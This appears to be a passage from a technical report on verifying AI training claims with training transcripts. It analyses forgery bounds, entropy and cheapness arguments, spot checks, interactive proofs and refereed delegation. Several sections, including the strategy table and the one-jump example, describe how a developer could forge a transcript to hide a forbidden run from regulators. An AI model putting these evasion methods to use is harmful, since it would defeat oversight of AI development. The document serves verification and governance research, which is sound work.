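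Under these conditions, if P = NP, a forger can find an acceptable transcript in polynomial time whenever one exists. The forger first asks whether any acceptable transcript begins with a 0. This question is in NP, because such a transcript would prove that the answer is yes. The forger writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, then asks the same question about the next bit. A transcript of m bits takes about m questions. Shavit's requirement that the forged transcript differ substantially from the true one does not change this result, since a program can count inserted and deleted examples in polynomial time.

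A proof that forging a transcript takes more than polynomial time would also show that P ≠ NP. The same is true if the verifier re-runs a few randomly chosen segments after the prover submits the transcript. If P = NP, the forger can estimate in polynomial time how likely a transcript is to pass, and so can search for one that is very likely to pass.

The argument does not cover a verifier with secrets. If the forger has to name a random 100-bit number that only the verifier knows, no amount of computation will help, whether or not P = NP. The argument also does not cover protocols in which the verifier and prover exchange many messages.

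A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that transcripts are secure. It would show that some problems in NP have hard instances, but forging a transcript might not be one of those problems. Even if it were, the hard instances might all involve strange data sets that no developer would use, and forging a transcript for an ordinary language model could still be easy.

### Why a smaller bound is also out of reach

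A verifier only needs forgery to take, say, ten times as much compute as training, not more than polynomial time. Proving this would not settle whether P = NP, because even if P = NP, the forger's polynomial-time method might take n¹⁰⁰ steps. But mathematicians can hardly ever prove lower bounds of this kind. For natural problems in NP, on computers without special restrictions on memory or design, the proven minimum running time is barely more than the time it takes to read the input.

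Matrix multiplication is an example. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes it as by far the largest part of the computation in AI training. The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ steps. The best theoretical methods take about n to the power of 2.371, but they are impractical on any realistic hardware. Nobody has proved that the task needs much more than n² steps, which is about what it takes to read the matrices. For n = 40,000, a size the paper gives for large language models, n³ is 40,000 times n². Nobody can therefore currently prove that even an honest training step needs anywhere near the compute that developers spend on it.

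One easy lower bound on the work of forgery is the work of writing the transcript. If the model has 100 billion weights and the verifier requires 1,000 complete checkpoints, the forger must write 10¹⁴ numbers. The example run took 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 billion times as many operations.

The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, does prove that problems of every difficulty exist. Let t(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n, where t(n) · log t(n) grows more slowly than g(n) and a machine can compute g(n) within g(n) steps. Then some yes-no problem can be solved in time proportional to g(n) but not within t(n). The proof constructs an artificial problem so that, for every program that keeps to the lower limit, the correct answer differs from the program's answer on at least one input.

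The theorem doesn't help with transcripts, because it gives no way to tell how hard a problem from outside its proof is. It also concerns the worst inputs rather than typical ones. And it compares problems that take different amounts of time to solve, while a transcript scheme needs a single problem whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

### What a conditional proof would need

A conditional proof uses a reduction, which converts an instance of a problem believed to be hard into a forgery task, runs the supposed forger on it, and converts the forger's transcript back into a solution. If the forger were fast, the problem would be easy.

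The proof gives a useful bound on compute only if the conversion takes little computation. If the hard problem takes at least 10²⁵ FLOP and the conversion takes 9 × 10²⁴, the proof shows only that the forger needs at least 10²⁴ FLOP. The conversion must also work for any transcript the forger produces, and the forger may have chosen the data, the settings and the training path to make forging easier.

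No such reduction from a standard problem is available for training. In an online forum, the commenter tjade273 pointed out that a paper about Proof-of-Training-Transcript contained a definition but no protocol. tjade273 also found the paper's outline of a solution unconvincing because it relied on a series of nonstandard assumptions about what is hard to compute.

### The entropy theorems

Jia and colleagues made the first theoretical arguments for the security of transcripts, which concern entropy. According to their Theorem 1, independent hardware noise makes the entropy of a run with given starting weights and batches grow in proportion to the number of steps T. If each step adds h bits, the run has roughly 2ʰᵀ likely paths, or about 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ for a run of 78,000 steps at one bit per step.

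The entropy of training makes it practically impossible for a thief to reproduce the owner's exact path by chance, but the verifier accepts any transcript whose segments pass recomputation. Entropy measures how many runs could have happened, which has little to do with how hard it is to write down one that passes. For example, a shuffled pack of cards has about 226 bits of entropy, but anyone can lay out 52 cards in some order within a minute.

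The theorem also depends on noise that a developer may want to remove. Jia and colleagues suggest that better random-number generators could eliminate most of it, which would make their scheme easier to use. With no noise, the entropy in Theorem 1 would be zero, but forgery would not become easier.

Theorem 2 concerns a thief who starts from the final weights and works backwards. It rests on the equation

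H(Wₜ₋₁ | Wₜ) = H(z) + H(η∇L(Wₜ₋₁) | Wₜ),

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. The last term cannot be negative, so Jia and colleagues conclude that there is at least as much uncertainty backwards as forwards.

This equation does not hold in general, because the entropy of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the entropies. For example, if every run starts from the same publicly known weights, the backward uncertainty at the first step is zero, while the forward uncertainty is still H(z). Jia and colleagues call their backward process "unconstrained", perhaps to exclude such cases. Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that forgery is hard, because the thief has more possible transcripts to choose from if many weights could have come before the final ones.

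### The cost of running training backwards

Jia and colleagues also make a direct argument about cost. To reverse a training step, a thief has to find earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0.

Jia and colleagues know of no formula that solves this equation for a deep network, so the thief has to use a numerical method that tries out candidates. Every such method must evaluate the left-hand side at least once, if only to confirm the answer, and each evaluation includes a gradient and so takes about as much computation as a training step. Reversing T steps should therefore take at least as much computation as T steps of training. Jia and colleagues know of no way to prove this formally, and they conjecture (Conjecture 1) that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding always takes at least as much computation as training the same model.

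The argument is reasonable for a thief who reverses the same number of ordinary steps one by one. Many other strategies fall outside it.

| What the forger does | Why the argument does not apply |
|---|---|
| Claims a shorter run | The bound is per step, so a claim of 7,800 steps instead of 78,000 reduces it to a tenth |
| Fills each batch with 128 copies of one example | The average gradient equals that of a single example, so the forger computes one gradient instead of 128 |
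| Reports steps so small that any result is within the tolerance | The forger need not compute the gradient at all |
| Constructs genuine steps only where the verifier will look | The other steps need not satisfy the equation |
| Trains forwards from a new start and steers towards the target | The forger does not reverse anything |
| Edits the true transcript | The forger already has the earlier weights |

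A verifier can block some of these strategies with additional rules, such as a minimum number of steps or a ban on repeated examples. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a thief who tried to shorten the run by reversing larger steps soon made errors that were too large. But a proof would have to cover every strategy the rules still allow.

Jia and colleagues discuss forward steering separately, and their list of approved algorithms excludes any that add a penalty to the loss for being far from the stolen weights. They add that the thief cannot easily hide this penalty in artificial data, because it has no gradient with respect to the data. This is an obstacle to finding such data by following that gradient, but other search methods might not need it.

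Conjecture 1 would also be too weak for Shavit's purposes, even if it were true. This kind of forgery would then take about as much compute as one training run, and a developer with a forbidden run to hide may be willing to spend that much.

### Cheapness as an explicit assumption

Fang and colleagues replaced the missing proof with an explicit assumption, which they call cheapness: no c-cheap algorithm exists for any c below 1. In symbols, every algorithm F that turns the data D and the target weights W_T into a valid transcript satisfies

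E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(𝒫)],

where 𝒫 is a transcript from honest training and C is its cost.

The formula is flawed because C depends only on the finished transcript, not on the method that produced it. Suppose someone discovered a shortcut that writes an ordinary transcript of 78,000 steps in one minute. C would still be the cost of 78,000 steps, so it would not reflect the time saved. To express what Fang and colleagues mean, C would have to measure how long the algorithm F runs.

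They then derive a property that any c-cheap algorithm must have. Let E and V be the average and the variance of the cost of honest transcripts, V_F the variance for the cheap algorithm, and a = √(3V_F). According to their Lemma 5, the cheap algorithm has at least a two-thirds chance of returning a transcript from a set that honest training reaches with a probability of at most ζ. They give the denominator of ζ as (E(1 − c) + a)², but their proof supports only

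ζ = V / (E(1 − c) − a)²,

and only if a is smaller than E(1 − c). The reason is that the cheap algorithm's costs may lie up to a above their average, which brings them closer to the honest average, not further from it.

For example, suppose honest transcripts cost 100 units on average with a standard deviation of 10, and a cheap algorithm has c = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. Then a is about 8.7 and ζ is about 5.9 per cent, whereas the published formula gives 2.9 per cent. Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might be able to detect forgers because the cheap algorithm keeps returning transcripts that honest training rarely produces. In the example, a verifier who rejected all such transcripts would also reject up to 5.9 per cent of honest ones.

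This kind of detection works only if the transcript shows that the run took little computation, for instance because the run is unusually short. The one-minute shortcut would return ordinary transcripts, so the lemma would not apply to it. Lemma 6, which gives the minimum number of honest runs a prover must draw before finding one that takes little computation, has a similar limit. If every honest run has the same number of steps, V is close to zero and the minimum becomes enormous, even if forgery is easy by other means.

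### The convex case and the open problem

Fang and colleagues contrast deep networks with convex problems, which have a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Everyone who trains for long enough on a convex problem reaches the same weights, so a forger can easily reach the target.

An example with one weight shows how little a transcript may then prove. Let the loss be L(w) = (w − 3)²/2, which is lowest at w = 3. The gradient is w − 3, and a training step is

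wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η(wₜ₋₁ − 3).

With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0, it takes 76 steps to come within 0.001 of the target. With η = 1 it takes one. The forger doesn't even need to take the steps, because the weight after t steps is

wₜ = 3 + (1 − η)ᵗ(w₀ − 3).

A forger can use this formula to compute the checkpoints of a million-step run directly. Every checkpoint is exactly what training would have produced, so the verifier has no reason to reject any of them, even though the forger has done almost none of the work. If cost means running time, the cheapness assumption is false for this problem. A certified seed would fix w₀ but would not stop the forger from using the formula.

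No such formula is available for deep networks. Their loss has many low points, and independent training runs usually end at different ones. It is not known whether someone who already has the weights at one low point can construct a valid path to it with less compute than training takes. Fang and colleagues compare this to transferring everything in one model to another. Existing transfer methods usually preserve only a model's behaviour on its task, not its exact weights.

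They conclude that proving such a protocol robust will require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. They call this a reduction to open problems in learning theory, but it is not a reduction in the technical sense, because they do not show that a secure protocol would solve any particular open problem. Their analysis explains why the obvious approach to a proof currently fails. It does not rule out other approaches, such as changing the training procedure or adding cryptography, which they recommend.

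The assumption about how much compute spoofing takes covers only valid transcripts. A full proof would also need to show that the tolerance separates noise from forgery and that the steps the verifier checks are representative of those it skips. Fang and colleagues also treat both as open questions.

### Computations with a provable minimum

For some computations, cryptographers can prove a minimum cost under stated assumptions. They design the task so that it has properties which training lacks.

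Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, is the simplest proof-of-work scheme. The verifier sends a fresh random string σ, and the prover must find an x such that the hash of σ and x together begins with k zeros. In the random oracle model, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The prover therefore needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about 1.1 trillion for k = 40, while the verifier computes a single hash. The proof is unconditional within this model, but applying it to a real hash function requires assuming that the function has no exploitable structure.

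Hashcash works because the prover cannot predict the output, even for inputs it chooses. Gradients are much more predictable. A small change to an example usually changes the gradient by a small amount that the forger can calculate, so the forger can tell which direction to search in.

Proofs of sequential work resemble training transcripts more closely. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan introduced them in 2013, and Cohen and Pietrzak published a simpler construction in 2018. The prover receives a fresh random string and computes N labels, each a hash of the string and certain earlier labels. The prover commits to all the labels, and the verifier then checks a random selection. In the Cohen–Pietrzak scheme, a prover who made fewer than (1 − α)N sequential hash calls passes s checks with probability at most about (1 − α)ˢ. With α = 0.1 and s = 100, this bound is about 1 in 38,000. The guarantee applies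 to elapsed time, because running hash calls in parallel doesn't add to the count.

The pattern of links between labels is essential. In a plain chain, where each label depends only on the one before, a prover could invent a label for the middle and compute both halves at the same time. Only one link would be false, and 100 random checks in a chain of a million links would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Cohen and Pietrzak add links between distant labels, so that a prover cannot save much time without making many labels false. Training is a plain chain, so a forger can skip most of a run with a single jump. The forger can also choose two checkpoints first and then look for data to connect them, whereas nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a hash function produce a chosen output.

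A theorem in *Training Witnesses* limits the probability that a record with at least k invalid updates will pass, assuming a trusted program signs the records. It does not limit the cost of making such a record, so a forger who can retry at almost no cost may still get one through. A record with no invalid updates always passes if it contains the final weights, regardless of how its maker obtained the record.

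In 2017, Ball, Rosen, Sabin and Vasudevan based proofs of work on specific algorithmic problems, without a random oracle. One of these problems is to determine, given two lists of n strings of zeros and ones, whether some string from the first list and some string from the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² comparisons, and the conjecture is that no method is substantially faster once the strings are long enough. Their security proof converts any instance into a set of random-looking ones, so a prover who was fast on random instances would be fast on all instances, contrary to the conjecture. Nobody knows how to convert an arbitrary training run into random ones.

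### Useful work from matrix multiplication

Komargodski and colleagues wanted a proof of work whose computation somebody actually needs. Their prover wants the product of two matrices A and B of its own choice. It derives two noise matrices E and F from a hash of A, B and a fresh random string, and computes

C′ = (A + E)(B + F).

If E and F are completely random, then so are A + E and B + F, even if A and B contain only zeros. A prover who could take a shortcut could therefore multiply random matrices faster than anyone knows how to. But removing the noise from C′ to recover AB takes two more multiplications, so an honest prover does three multiplications, while a prover who doesn't need the result does one.

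To avoid this, Komargodski and colleagues use low-rank noise, meaning that each noise matrix is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. If the narrow side has length r, each multiplication involving the noise takes about n²r steps instead of n³. The scheme needs seven of these multiplications, which add about 0.6 per cent to the n³ steps of the textbook method when n = 40,000 and r = 32.

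Low-rank noise lets a prover save work by setting A and B to zero, because the product is then EF, which is quick to compute. The proof of work therefore uses a hash of all the intermediate results of the multiplication instead of the final product. The prover computes these results as (n/r)³ blocks of r × r numbers. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can compute all the blocks substantially faster than the best known method for general matrices. In the simple version of the protocol, the verifier repeats the computation, so verification doesn't save compute.

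For small r, part of this conjecture follows from the length of the output. The blocks contain n³/r numbers, and writing them takes at least that many steps. The best theoretical method comes close to this minimum, but the textbook method takes r times as many steps. When r = 32, the output length therefore guarantees only a thirty-second of the textbook method's steps, and any higher minimum depends on fast methods remaining impractical.

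All of this relies on being able to add noise to two matrices, multiply them, and subtract the effect of the noise afterwards. No equivalent method is known for training. Noise added to the starting weights would pass through thousands of nonlinear steps, and nobody knows how to remove its effect from the final model.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) extends the idea of useful work to running a finished model, but its result does not cover training. It gives a lower bound on the cost of producing a model's outputs and the cryptographic proofs that accompany them. For the proofs, it assumes a large part of what one would want to prove, namely that advance computation can save at most a small fraction of the cost.

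### Proof of a computation and proof of compute

A verifier may want to know whether a particular computation gave a particular result, or how much compute the prover used. The verifier can check the result with a succinct argument, a short cryptographic proof that a program gave that result, even if no one has proved a lower bound on the compute the program needs. Hash puzzles show how much compute the prover used, but not whether it went into anything useful.

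A verifier could attach a hash puzzle to every transcript, and any spoof would then cost at least as much as the puzzle. But honest developers would have to solve the puzzle too. If training costs T, spoofing the transcript costs S and the puzzle costs P, the total cost is S + P for a spoofer and T + P for an honest developer. The spoofer's total is still lower as long as S is less than T. If S is close to zero and the puzzle costs nine times as much as training, the spoofer's total is about 90 per cent of the honest developer's, and the honest developer's total is ten times the cost of training alone.

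Proofs of useful work would avoid most of this waste. In principle, a verifier could demand them for the matrix multiplications in a declared run. If the conjecture of Komargodski and colleagues holds, a spoof would then take about as much computation as the run it describes. The scheme uses exact arithmetic, so it would first have to be adapted to the rounded arithmetic used in training. Even then, a developer with a large forbidden run could declare a small permitted one and produce the required proofs by multiplying matrices unrelated to training.

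In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer of a restricted kind of network can hold a short proof that they trained it, which nobody else could feasibly produce. That short proof establishes who trained the network, but not that they did the claimed computation or used the claimed data.

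Faster training methods affect only claims about compute. Strassen's method, for example, splits each of two matrices into four blocks and multiplies the matrices using seven block multiplications instead of eight. A developer who used it could report a truthful transcript, with checkpoints that are correct up to rounding, while performing fewer operations than the standard formula implies. If a better method halved the computation, a developer could declare 10²⁵ FLOP, use only 5 × 10²⁴ on the declared run, and use the rest on an undeclared one.

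Any minimum number of FLOP for forging a transcript would hold only until someone found a faster way to train, because a forger could use that method too. A lasting bound would have to compare forgery with the fastest possible honest training, and nobody can prove how fast that is.

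## How little work a verifier can do in theory

A transcript scheme also needs a verifier who does far less work than the developer. The simplest way to save work is to re-run a few random segments. This finds spoofs with many false segments but usually misses a spoof with only one. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have developed ways of checking a computation that find even a single error with little work, though each has a drawback.

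### Random spot checks

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs q segments picked at random, it finds at least one false segment with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)^q.

When 10 per cent of the segments are false, 44 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of finding one. This number does not depend on the length of the transcript, so the checks cover 4.4 per cent of a run with 1,000 segments and 0.0044 per cent of a run with a million. Spot checks therefore work well against a developer who has falsified a fixed share of the run, for instance by misreporting the data for every tenth segment.

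Random spot checks work badly against a single false segment. If a run has 1,000 segments and one is false, q random checks without repeats find it with probability q/1,000. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the verifier has to check 950 segments, which is almost the whole run. Shorter segments don't help, because with 10,000 segments the verifier needs 9,500 checks, each a tenth as long.

A forger often needs only one false segment, because it can connect any two sets of weights. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer's run took 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 1,000 equal segments. The developer reports the first 400 segments truthfully and adds one segment that supposedly leads from there to the final weights. The transcript shows a permitted run of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer has used no compute on the spoof. A verifier who re-runs 40 of the 401 segments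 has a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

A thief who has only the final weights must pay for the genuine segments, but can choose how many to report. If the owner's run had 1,000 segments and the verifier makes 10 checks, the thief faces these odds:

| Segments reported, including one jump | Training the thief must do, as a share of the owner's | Chance that 10 checks find the jump |
|---|---|---|
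| 20 | 1.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 10% |
| 400 | 39.9% | 2.5% |

### Choosing which segments to check

A jump usually moves the weights further than ordinary training does, so Jia and colleagues have the verifier re-run the largest updates of each epoch instead of random ones. Fang and colleagues object that this rule considers the size of each update in isolation, so a forger can control what the verifier checks by including a few genuine but unusually large updates in every epoch and splitting the jump into pieces smaller than those.

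Fang and colleagues also write that a better rule would have to select a representative set of updates, meaning one that contains at least one invalid update whenever the transcript contains any. Checking a representative set is as good as checking every update. It saves work if selecting and checking the set takes less computation than re-running the whole transcript.

They assume that every transcript has a representative subset smaller than itself. Under their definition, this is trivially true for any transcript of two or more updates, because an invalid update is a representative subset by itself, and if every update is valid, any subset is representative. The difficulty is finding the subset without first re-running every update.

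A fixed rule, such as checking every tenth update, fails because the forger can put the jump in an update that won't be checked. A better rule would have to infer from some updates whether others are valid. Fang and colleagues suggest looking for updates that were necessary to reach the final weights, or that could not exist if earlier updates were wrong. They add that researchers who study training algorithms have worked on similar questions without solving them.

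Part of the problem is that training can continue from any weights, so re-running the genuine steps after a jump reveals nothing about it.

### Making one error visible everywhere

Proof systems avoid this problem by encoding the record of a computation so that one error changes almost the entire encoded record. The encoding uses a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p.

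For any record of 1,000 numbers, exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less has those numbers as its values at the points 1 to 1,000. The encoded record is the list of that polynomial's values at all p points. Two different polynomials of degree 999 or less agree at no more than 999 points, so a forger who changes one number in the record changes the encoded record nearly everywhere. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, comparing the two encoded records at one random point misses the change with a probability of less than one in 2 quadrillion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this limit on agreement to polynomials in several variables.

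However, the verifier has no correct record to compare against, so a proof system must also let the verifier check that the encoded record follows the rules of the computation.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Freivalds' test applies the same idea to a single matrix product. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, compares it with later methods. Suppose the prover claims that D is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Once the prover has committed to D, the verifier takes three steps:

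1. It picks a vector x of n random numbers.
2. It computes Bx and then A(Bx).
3. It computes Dx and accepts if the two results are equal.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications. The test does this three times, so it takes 3n², while the textbook method of computing AB takes n³. For n = 4,096, the test needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, or about 1,365 times fewer.

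If D is wrong, some row of D − AB contains a nonzero number. Multiplying that row by x multiplies this number by one entry of x. Whatever the other entries are, only one of the p possible values of that entry makes the result zero, so a wrong D passes with a probability of at most 1/p. A verifier who uses only zeros and ones for x accepts a wrong D up to half the time. Repeating the check 20 times reduces this to about one in a million and still takes 68 times fewer multiplications than computing AB.

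A verifier who recomputed random entries of D would do much worse. D has 16.8 million entries, and if only one were wrong, the verifier would have to recompute 15.9 million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Freivalds' test requires no extra computation from the prover. It also works against a prover with unlimited computing power, provided the prover cannot predict x. But it requires exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, A(Bx) and Dx differ slightly even when the prover is honest, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a forger can hide errors of that size.

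For a whole training run, the amount of data becomes a problem. If the run of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP consisted entirely of products of this size, it would contain about 5 × 10¹³ of them. Checking them all would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the run's computation. But the prover would have to hand over every product, about 8 × 10²⁰ numbers in total.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without reading its terms. The prover claims that H is the sum of a polynomial g(x₁, …, xᵥ) over all 2ᵛ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The two parties then process one variable per round.

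A small example in arithmetic modulo 101 shows how this works. Let

g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y.

Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 10. A dishonest prover claims 12.

In the first round, the prover must send the polynomial g₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is 8X + 1. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed sum, 12. The true polynomial gives 1 + 9 = 10 and would fail this check, so the prover sends a false one, say 8X + 2, which gives 2 + 10 = 12. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes 8 × 5 + 2 = 42. The prover must now convince the verifier that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 42, when it is actually 41.

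In the second round, the prover must send g(5, Y), which is really 11Y + 15. It again needs a false polynomial, so it sends 10Y + 16, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets 86 from the prover's polynomial. This time the verifier can compute g(5, 7) itself. It gets 92, so it rejects the claim. The prover would have escaped only if the verifier had picked 1, because the false polynomial agrees with the true one only at Y = 1.

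If g has v variables, each of degree at most k, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most vk/p. A sum of about a million terms has 20 variables and takes 20 rounds. If g has degree 2 in each variable, the prover sends three numbers per round, or 60 in all. The verifier does a few operations on each number and evaluates g once. The prover must add up all the terms, but the number of terms halves each round, so its total work is proportional to 2ᵛ if it can easily obtain the values of g.

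Thaler verifies the product of two n × n matrices with a single sum-check, which takes 12 rounds for n = 4,096. The prover can compute the product by any method and then does additional work proportional only to n². In Thaler's experiment with n = 2,048, the multiplication took 18 seconds with ordinary integers and 74 seconds in a finite field. Proving took another 0.13 seconds, and verification took 2.9 seconds.

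The protocol's main advantage over Freivalds' test is that the verifier does not need to see intermediate results. If the prover squares a matrix k times in succession, Freivalds' test requires all k results. With sum-checks, the verifier can reduce a claim about one value of an encoded result to a claim about one value of the encoded matrix before it, and repeat this step back to the original matrix. The prover sends only the final matrix and a few numbers per round.

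### Interactive proofs for whole computations

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) extends this method to general computations. It represents a computation as a layered circuit, in which each gate performs a simple operation on values from the layer before. The prover states the output. A sum-check then reduces the claim about the output to a claim about one random point in the encoded values of the preceding layer. The prover and verifier repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the verifier can encode itself to check the final claim.

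The verifier's work grows with the input length n and the number of layers d, but only logarithmically with the number of gates S. The guarantee rests on no unproven assumption and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The circuit must have a short description, so that the verifier can tell how the gates connect without reading them all. Training should meet this condition, because it repeats the same kind of step many times.

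Thaler gives the verifier's work as n + d log S, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the input, d is the number of layers in the computation and S is its total number of operations. Suppose the run of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an input of about 10¹³ tokens and a million steps, each with 10,000 layers. Then d is 10¹⁰ and log S is about 83, so the verifier does roughly 10¹³ operations. Even if the omitted factors multiplied this by 1,000, the verifier would do less than two billionths of the training computation.

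The prover has to do more work than the verifier. A naive prover needs time proportional to at least S³. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler later reduced it to a constant multiple of S for circuits with a regular pattern of connections. In Thaler's experiments, this prover was less than ten times slower than a program that only evaluated the circuit.

The proof runs from the output back to the input, so the prover needs the value of every gate. It could save checkpoints and recompute the layers between them, but even one step of the example run has 6.8 × 10¹⁸ values. Thaler expects provers to run out of memory long before they run out of time. Rounding and nonlinear functions would also require many more gates, because a finite field has only exact addition and multiplication.

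Interactive proofs of this kind offer no saving when a computation needs about as much memory as time, as Kalai (2018) explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*. Training needs far less memory than time, so this limit matters little here. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) gave an interactive proof for any computation with T steps and memory M. The verifier's work is proportional to M · T^ε, where ε can be any fixed positive number, and the prover's work is at most a fixed power of T. It is not known whether the factor T^ε is necessary.

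### Checkable proofs and succinct arguments

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits of it. According to the PCP theorem, a prover can turn any proof of length T into one whose length is at most a fixed power of T, and the verifier can catch a false proof with some constant probability by reading only three bits. Repeating the check raises that probability.

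Such a proof is far too long to send. Even with only one bit for each of the example run's 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would fill 850 billion terabytes. The prover also can't just keep the proof and answer questions about it, because a dishonest prover could invent each bit after seeing the question.

In 1992, Joe Kilian used hashes to avoid sending the verifier the whole proof. The prover writes the long proof, computes a Merkle tree over it and sends only the hash at the top, which commits the prover to every bit. The verifier then requests the bits at positions it chooses, and the prover sends them with the hashes that link them to the top. For a proof of 6.8 × 10²⁴ bits, the tree has 83 levels, so each bit comes with about 83 hashes of 32 bytes. If reading three bits exposes a false proof half the time, 40 repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a trillion and require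 the prover to send about 320 kilobytes.

Kilian's method assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them and cheat, so computer scientists call the result an argument rather than a proof.

In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the need for questions from the verifier by having the prover compute the positions from a hash of its own commitment and send everything in one message. As with segments chosen by a hash of the transcript, a forger can then retry until it gets positions that don't expose the forgery. With 40 repetitions this would take about a trillion attempts, which is feasible. With 128 repetitions it would take about 3 × 10³⁸, and the message would still be only about one megabyte. A verifier who re-runs training segments can't protect itself this way as easily, because each additional check requires re-running a whole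 segment.

Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle. Kalai points out that researchers have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Many later schemes avoid the oracle but rely on "knowledge assumptions", which are unusually strong assumptions that an attacker can compute its answers only in certain ways.

Unlike re-running, succinct arguments guarantee that an invalid spoof takes a minimum amount of computation, if certain problems are as hard as assumed. If trial and error is the best way to find two inputs with the same 256-bit hash, it takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, some 50 trillion times the number of operations in the example run. Succinct arguments don't make valid spoofs harder, because a prover can correctly prove that every step is genuine training.

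### Two provers who disagree

A verifier can also save work by questioning more than one prover. In a multi-prover interactive proof, it asks related questions of two provers who cannot communicate and compares their answers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed around 1990 that one short question to each prover is enough to check any computation. But the guarantee fails if the provers can coordinate their answers, and Kalai considers it unrealistic to rule this out in many applications.

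Refereed delegation allows the provers to communicate and instead requires that at least one of them be honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) and the later journal article *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describe protocols in which the verifier always obtains the correct result under this condition.

The main protocol uses bisection. Both provers run the same program from the same starting state and commit to their results with hashes. If the final hashes match, the verifier accepts the result. If they differ, it asks both provers for the hash of the state halfway through. The disagreement arose in the second half if these hashes match, and in the first half otherwise. The verifier repeats this on the relevant half until it finds a single step where the provers agree on the state before it but not on the state after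 it. It then recomputes that step and rejects any prover whose result is wrong.

For a run of 78,000 steps, bisection finds the disputed step in at most 17 questions. If the provers continue bisecting within that step, 83 questions in total are enough to narrow a dispute over 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations to a single operation. The provers can commit to each state with a Merkle tree, so they need to show the verifier only the numbers that the disputed operation uses.

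Bisection can find the jump that spot checks miss. If a forger reports a transcript of 1,000 segments with one jump and an honest prover repeats the declared run, their records agree up to the jump and differ after it, so the verifier can find the false segment with ten questions instead of 950 checks. If the forger's record later returns to the correct one and departs again, bisection may not find the first false step, but any false step is enough to prove the transcript false.

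*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Its protocol first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operator within it, such as one matrix multiplication. The verifier recomputes only that operator, which *Verde* estimates takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if honest provers get exactly the same results. Two honest provers whose chips add numbers in different orders will get different hashes, perhaps from the first step on. Bisection would then lead the verifier to a harmless rounding difference, and the verifier might reject an honest prover whose chips round differently from its own. The verifier cannot allow for small differences because it compares only hashes. Arun and colleagues therefore use software that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order.

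The condition that one prover is honest is harder to meet in government oversight than in rented computing. A customer who pays for training can hire two companies, but a government inspecting a developer would need a second party to repeat the entire run, with a comparable cluster and access to the developer's data. If both provers are dishonest and report the same false result, the verifier sees no dispute. If they report different false results, Arun and colleagues' protocol exposes one and accepts the other's.

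Refereed delegation also only resolves disputes about what a given program produces. In an ownership dispute, the owner and the thief may submit transcripts with different seeds and data, so the search for a disagreement has no common starting point.

Rival provers may not need to be honest if they have opposing interests. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) points to commercial uses of refereed delegation in which provers gain financially by telling the truth. The paper extends the approach to deciding which of two models is more accurate. The provers report the models' answers and the correct answers for a sample of inputs. If they disagree about a value, the verifier looks it up and from then on trusts the prover who was right. The verifier needs to look up only one correct answer, which could require an expensive laboratory experiment. In the most demanding version,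 the verifier must distinguish models whose error rates are both close to zero, and the provers may need time that grows exponentially with input length.

### What the verifier's saving costs

In the table below, n is the input length (for Freivalds' test, the side length of the matrices), T is the number of operations, S is the number of gates, and d is the number of layers. "Poly" means a fixed power of the quantity in brackets, and "polylog" means a fixed power of its logarithm.

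| Method | Prover's work | Verifier's work | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running q of m segments | The run itself | q/m of the run | Many false segments |
| Freivalds' test | The product itself | Proportional to n² | Random numbers that the prover cannot predict |
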